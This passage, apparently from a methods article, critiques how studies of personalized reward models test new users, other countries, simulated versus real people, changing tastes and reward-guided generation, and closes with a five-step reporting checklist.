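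In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) found no gain from personalization for new PRISM users. They trained on 1,232 participants and tested on 139 others, who averaged 14.5 comparisons each. The pooled baseline scored 64.5%, and the best personalized method, PReF, scored 62.7%. LoRe scored 56.5%, which is 8.0 points below the baseline, whereas Bose and colleagues had reported a gain of 10.0 points. But Rezk and colleagues fine-tuned a much smaller language model and altered PReF to score single responses, so their results don't directly test the published versions.

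### Sign-up

If a model knows nothing about newcomers, a claim that it works at sign-up can only mean that its default is about as good as the pooled baseline. A stronger claim requires information other than ratings, such as answers to a sign-up form or questions the person has asked elsewhere.

P-GenRM's "cold-start" test uses past questions. They come from LaMP-QA, a public dataset in which people ask for advice on the Stack Exchange websites and explain what they need. Each question comes with a list of points that a good answer for that person should cover. The test has three steps:

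1. Six language models answer the questions. Three judge models score every answer against the asker's list, and the total scores give a reference ranking of the six.
2. Each reward model scores the same answers. It doesn't see the list, but it gets three items from the asker's history. Its total scores give a second ranking.
3. The researchers measure the agreement between the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 on average for unrelated ones.

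P-GenRM was trained only on the Chatbot Arena and PRISM data in PersonalRewardBench, so the test users and the data source were both new to it. Its correlation averaged 0.638 over three subject areas, compared with 0.619 for Qwen3-235B, a much larger general-purpose model, and 0.524 for its base model, Llama 3.1 8B.

P-GenRM's lead over Qwen3-235B is the smallest this test can measure. With six models to rank, Spearman's correlation can change only in steps of 0.057, and swapping two neighbouring models in the ranking is enough to change it by one step. P-GenRM was one step ahead in two subject areas and one step behind in the third.

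A more basic problem is that the test ranks language models rather than responses for a particular person. A reward model with no information about the askers could score perfectly by favoring the language models that usually write better answers. Mistakes about individuals also tend to cancel out in the totals. Two of the three judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are among the six models in the ranking, and the results include no pooled reward model. The test therefore gives little support to the claim that P-GenRM personalizes well at sign-up.

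### Another product

*Personalized RewardBench* (not to be confused with PersonalRewardBench) also uses LaMP-QA, but it scores 2,830 pairs of responses, each for a different person. For each pair, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response to satisfy the asker's list of points and another to avoid them, and the first counts as preferred. No asker chose between the two, so the benchmark tests whether a model can infer someone's stated needs, which is related to predicting their choice but not the same.

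The researchers trained five kinds of reward model on Chatbot Arena data. They had to change the methods that normally store something for each user ID, because every person in the benchmark is new and asks only one question. The adapted PAL, for example, uses a small network to predict a person's weights from their five most recent posts.

In the main version of the experiment, several methods seem to transfer well. But the researchers also repeated it with a smaller language model. The table compares methods that receive a description of the person with a Bradley–Terry baseline trained without one. Gains over that baseline are in percentage points, and all figures are averages over the benchmark's three subject areas:

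| | Built on Llama 3.1 8B | Built on Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of Bradley–Terry baseline, % | 59.2 | 70.4 |
| Gain of Bradley–Terry with description | +1.9 | −1.9 |
| Gain of GPO | +6.0 | −4.3 |
| Gain of VPL | +7.4 | −14.1 |
| Gain of PAL | −3.9 | −17.7 |
| Gain of SynthesizeMe | +0.6 | −3.3 |

With the smaller model, the baseline is 11 points more accurate and every gain is negative. The large gains in the first column therefore depend on a baseline that transferred badly. They also have little to do with the person. Without the description, GPO and VPL built on the 8B model already beat the baseline by about 5 points, and the description adds only 1.0 points for GPO and 2.4 for VPL. (The baseline itself may not be entirely impersonal, because the paper's appendix describes it as receiving some user context even without the description.)

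General-purpose models did better without knowing anything about the user. Gemini 3 Flash scored between 72% and 76% in the three subject areas, although it had the advantage of judging its own responses. The paper attributes such scores to an overlap between personal needs and what most people want. The human ratings suggest that a model can also pick many of the preferred responses on quality alone, since annotators rated those about 4.9 out of 5 for general helpfulness and the rejected ones only 4.3 to 4.6.

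When a model does badly on this benchmark, the cause is hard to identify because the people, the topics, the way the responses were written and the information about the user all differ from the training data. A developer could introduce these changes one at a time to find out which hurt performance, starting with new users from Chatbot Arena itself.

### Another country

A claim that a reward model will work in another country needs a test that leaves that country out of training. With PRISM, for example, a researcher could test on one region and train on the rest of the world, if the region has enough participants. A random split of the same people can't support the claim, because it puts people from every well-represented country in both groups. The pooled baseline must also train without the region, or it will have an unfair advantage.

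Testing on users from many countries supports a claim about new regions only if the model hasn't already trained on people from those regions. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026) recruited participants evenly across continents for *FSPO*, but region was also one of the traits that defined the simulated people in their training data. Their study is better evidence that a model trained on simulated people can serve real ones.

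### From simulated to real people

Singh and colleagues wrote descriptions of 1,500 imaginary people who differ in age, gender and region, and had a language model choose between responses on their behalf. If a description didn't settle a choice, the language model picked a response at random and added a detail to the description so that later choices would be consistent. The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 3B to answer a new question after reading several of a person's labelled comparisons. The trained model writes the responses, so the method needs no separate reward model.

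The first test used new questions and simulated people who were absent from training. GPT-4o read each person's description and judged which of two responses suited them better. With eight comparisons per person, FSPO's responses beat those of the original Llama model 82.6% of the time. Much of this advantage may not come from personalization, because a model trained with the same objective but, it appears, without the person's comparisons won 72.4% of the time. With fewer comparisons, FSPO did no better than that model, winning 65.7% of the time with one, 69.3% with two and 72.1% with four.

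For the second test, the researchers recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Participants first labelled some pairs, then compared two responses to new questions drawn from a set of 11. The order of the responses gave them no cue. They preferred FSPO's response 68.2% of the time over the original model's, and 72.3% of the time over that of a model fine-tuned on the simulated data without personalization.

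The win rate against the original model fell from 82.6% with simulated people to 68.2% with real participants. The judge changed as well, so the drop isn't purely due to the people. Still, the lower figure is much better evidence for a product. The paper's significance test somewhat overstates the precision of the result because it treats every judgement as independent, although each participant made several.

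The study doesn't show how much of the preference came from personalization. The fine-tuned model seems to be a weak baseline, since FSPO won against it more often than against the original model. The strongest non-personalized model in the simulations, which had a 72.4% win rate, wasn't included in the human study. A blind comparison between that model and FSPO would have come closest to measuring the gain from personalization. The questions were about matters such as hobbies and travel, and Singh and colleagues deliberately left out questions about values, so their result provides little evidence about the controversial topics in PRISM.

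### Changing tastes

A test of whether a model keeps working needs to score the model on the same people at several dates. Otherwise the score may change only because some people have left. The pooled baseline is just as important here, because people may start asking harder questions even if their tastes stay the same.

In this invented example, the researcher trains both models on data up to December and tests them in January and June. The last column gives the June accuracy after refitting each person's weights to recent comparisons, as many as the old weights were based on:

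| | January | June | June, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized model | 70% | 65% | 68% |
| Pooled baseline | 63% | 62% | 62% |
| Gain | +7 | +3 | +6 |

The pooled baseline loses only one point, so the June comparisons are not much harder to predict. The gain falls by four points, and refitting recovers three of them. Most of the loss therefore comes from outdated weights, and the developer could fix it by updating each person's weights without retraining the shared part. If refitting hadn't helped, the more likely explanation would be that people had begun to care about qualities the shared part doesn't represent.

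### From ranking responses to writing them

Known-user and new-user tests both score a reward model on existing responses. An assistant has to write new ones, and a reward model that ranks existing responses well may still be a poor guide for writing them.

Rezk and colleagues tested this with reward-guided decoding, a way to personalize an assistant without training a separate language model for each person. The language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the method takes the most probable candidates and picks the one with the highest score:

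score(v) = log π(v) + λ · r_u(x, text so far + v)

Here π(v) is the probability that the language model gives to token v, and λ sets the influence of the personal reward. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and the person's reward is higher by 0.5 for the second. The first token's log probability is higher by log(0.6/0.3), or about 0.69. With λ = 1, the reward adds only 0.5 to the second token's relative score, so the first still scores higher. With λ = 2, it adds 1, and the second scores higher. A reward model can therefore predict a person's preference correctly without changing the text.

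To compare the output with something a real person wrote, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from the abstracts and titles of academic papers. In each comparison, the preferred response is the author's own title and the rejected one is the title of a similar paper. The 126 test authors were absent from training and supplied comparisons for adaptation. The researchers then generated titles and measured their overlap with the authors' real titles using ROUGE-1, which counts shared words. These are the results with the largest language model, which has 7 billion parameters:

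| | Ranking accuracy, % | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 85.0 | 45.96 |
| LoRe | 65.6 | 45.97 |
| LoRe, with a different training schedule | 85.0 | 41.07 |
| PReF | 51.5 | 45.82 |
| No reward model | | 45.46 |
| No reward model, relevant past examples in the prompt | | 48.90 |

The pooled model is 19 points more accurate than LoRe at ranking titles, but the titles generated with the two models match the authors' titles equally well. PReF ranks titles barely better than chance, yet the titles generated with it are almost as good. The second version of LoRe ranks as accurately as the pooled model, but its generated titles are worse on average and vary widely between runs. In this experiment, neither high accuracy nor a gain over the baseline would have helped a developer choose a reward model.

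These results may not generalize far. The near-identical ROUGE scores may mean that the reward term was too weak to change many tokens, in which case the experiment tests this way of using a reward more than it tests the reward models. Guided decoding also requires scores for unfinished text, while most of these reward models were trained on complete responses. The comparisons may also be a poor measure of taste, because a model can probably pick many of the right titles by matching them to the abstract. Word overlap with a single title is a crude measure too, since an author might have been happy with a very different one.

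The personal data did contain something useful, since the method that puts examples in the prompt beat the best reward-guided method by 2.9 points with the 7-billion-parameter model. With the two smallest language models, the same method did worse than the pooled reward model. It may not have needed to learn from the authors' choices, because their earlier titles already show how they write.

A reward model shouldn't judge text it helped produce. When Rezk and colleagues let the pooled model do so, it rated the titles it had helped produce above those written without a reward model 99.9% of the time, although ROUGE-1 improved by only half a point. High scores of this kind show that the decoding method found text that the reward model scores highly, but they can't show whether the person would like it.

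*Personalized RewardBench* claims that its accuracy scores predict the quality of generated text. It used six reward models to guide a small language model, both by picking the best of 16 answers and by training the language model with reinforcement learning. A judge then scored the answers against each person's list of points. The correlation between the reward models' accuracy ranking and their answer-quality ranking was 0.26 for picking answers and 0.37 for training. Both are higher than the correlations for PersonalRewardBench, which range from 0.03 to 0.14.

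These correlations are still weak evidence because, with only six reward models, about a third of random orderings would reach 0.26 and a quarter would reach 0.37. The most accurate reward model led to the best answers both times, but the least accurate one, at 54%, led to the second best.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a language model with P-GenRM as the reward. Its average rating from three judge models, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 2.95 to 3.35, higher than the 3.16 of a model almost nine times as large. This shows that P-GenRM can improve generated text, as rated by other language models. But the researchers didn't train a second language model with a pooled reward for comparison, so some of the improvement may come from writing responses that almost anyone would prefer.

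### Reporting both tests

A study that reports both a known-user and a new-user test can avoid most of these problems with five steps:

1. Fix the claim before looking at any test scores. Specify which people the model will serve, how many ratings they will have supplied, and whether the claim is about ranking responses or writing them.
2. Hold out the new users first, along with a separate group for choosing settings. Only then divide each person's comparisons, by date if possible. Report how many people the activity filters removed.
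3. Match k. Give new users the number of comparisons in the claim. Score known users once with their full histories, and once with user parts refitted from the same k.
4. Run the non-personalized baseline on each block of test comparisons. It should start from the same language model as the personalized one, train on the same comparisons and get as much tuning.
5. Report the two gains separately, each with a standard error calculated across people. If readers need a single figure, weight the gains by the share of known and new users in the product, and state that share.

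In a hypothetical example, a developer might report a gain of 5.2 points (standard error 0.8) on later comparisons from 300 known users. For 300 new users, the gain might be 1.9 points (standard error 0.9) when each has rated ten pairs (k = 10) and −0.4 points (standard error 0.5) when they have rated none (k = 0). The developer could then claim better predictions for existing users and, more cautiously, for newcomers who have rated ten pairs, but not for people who have just signed up.
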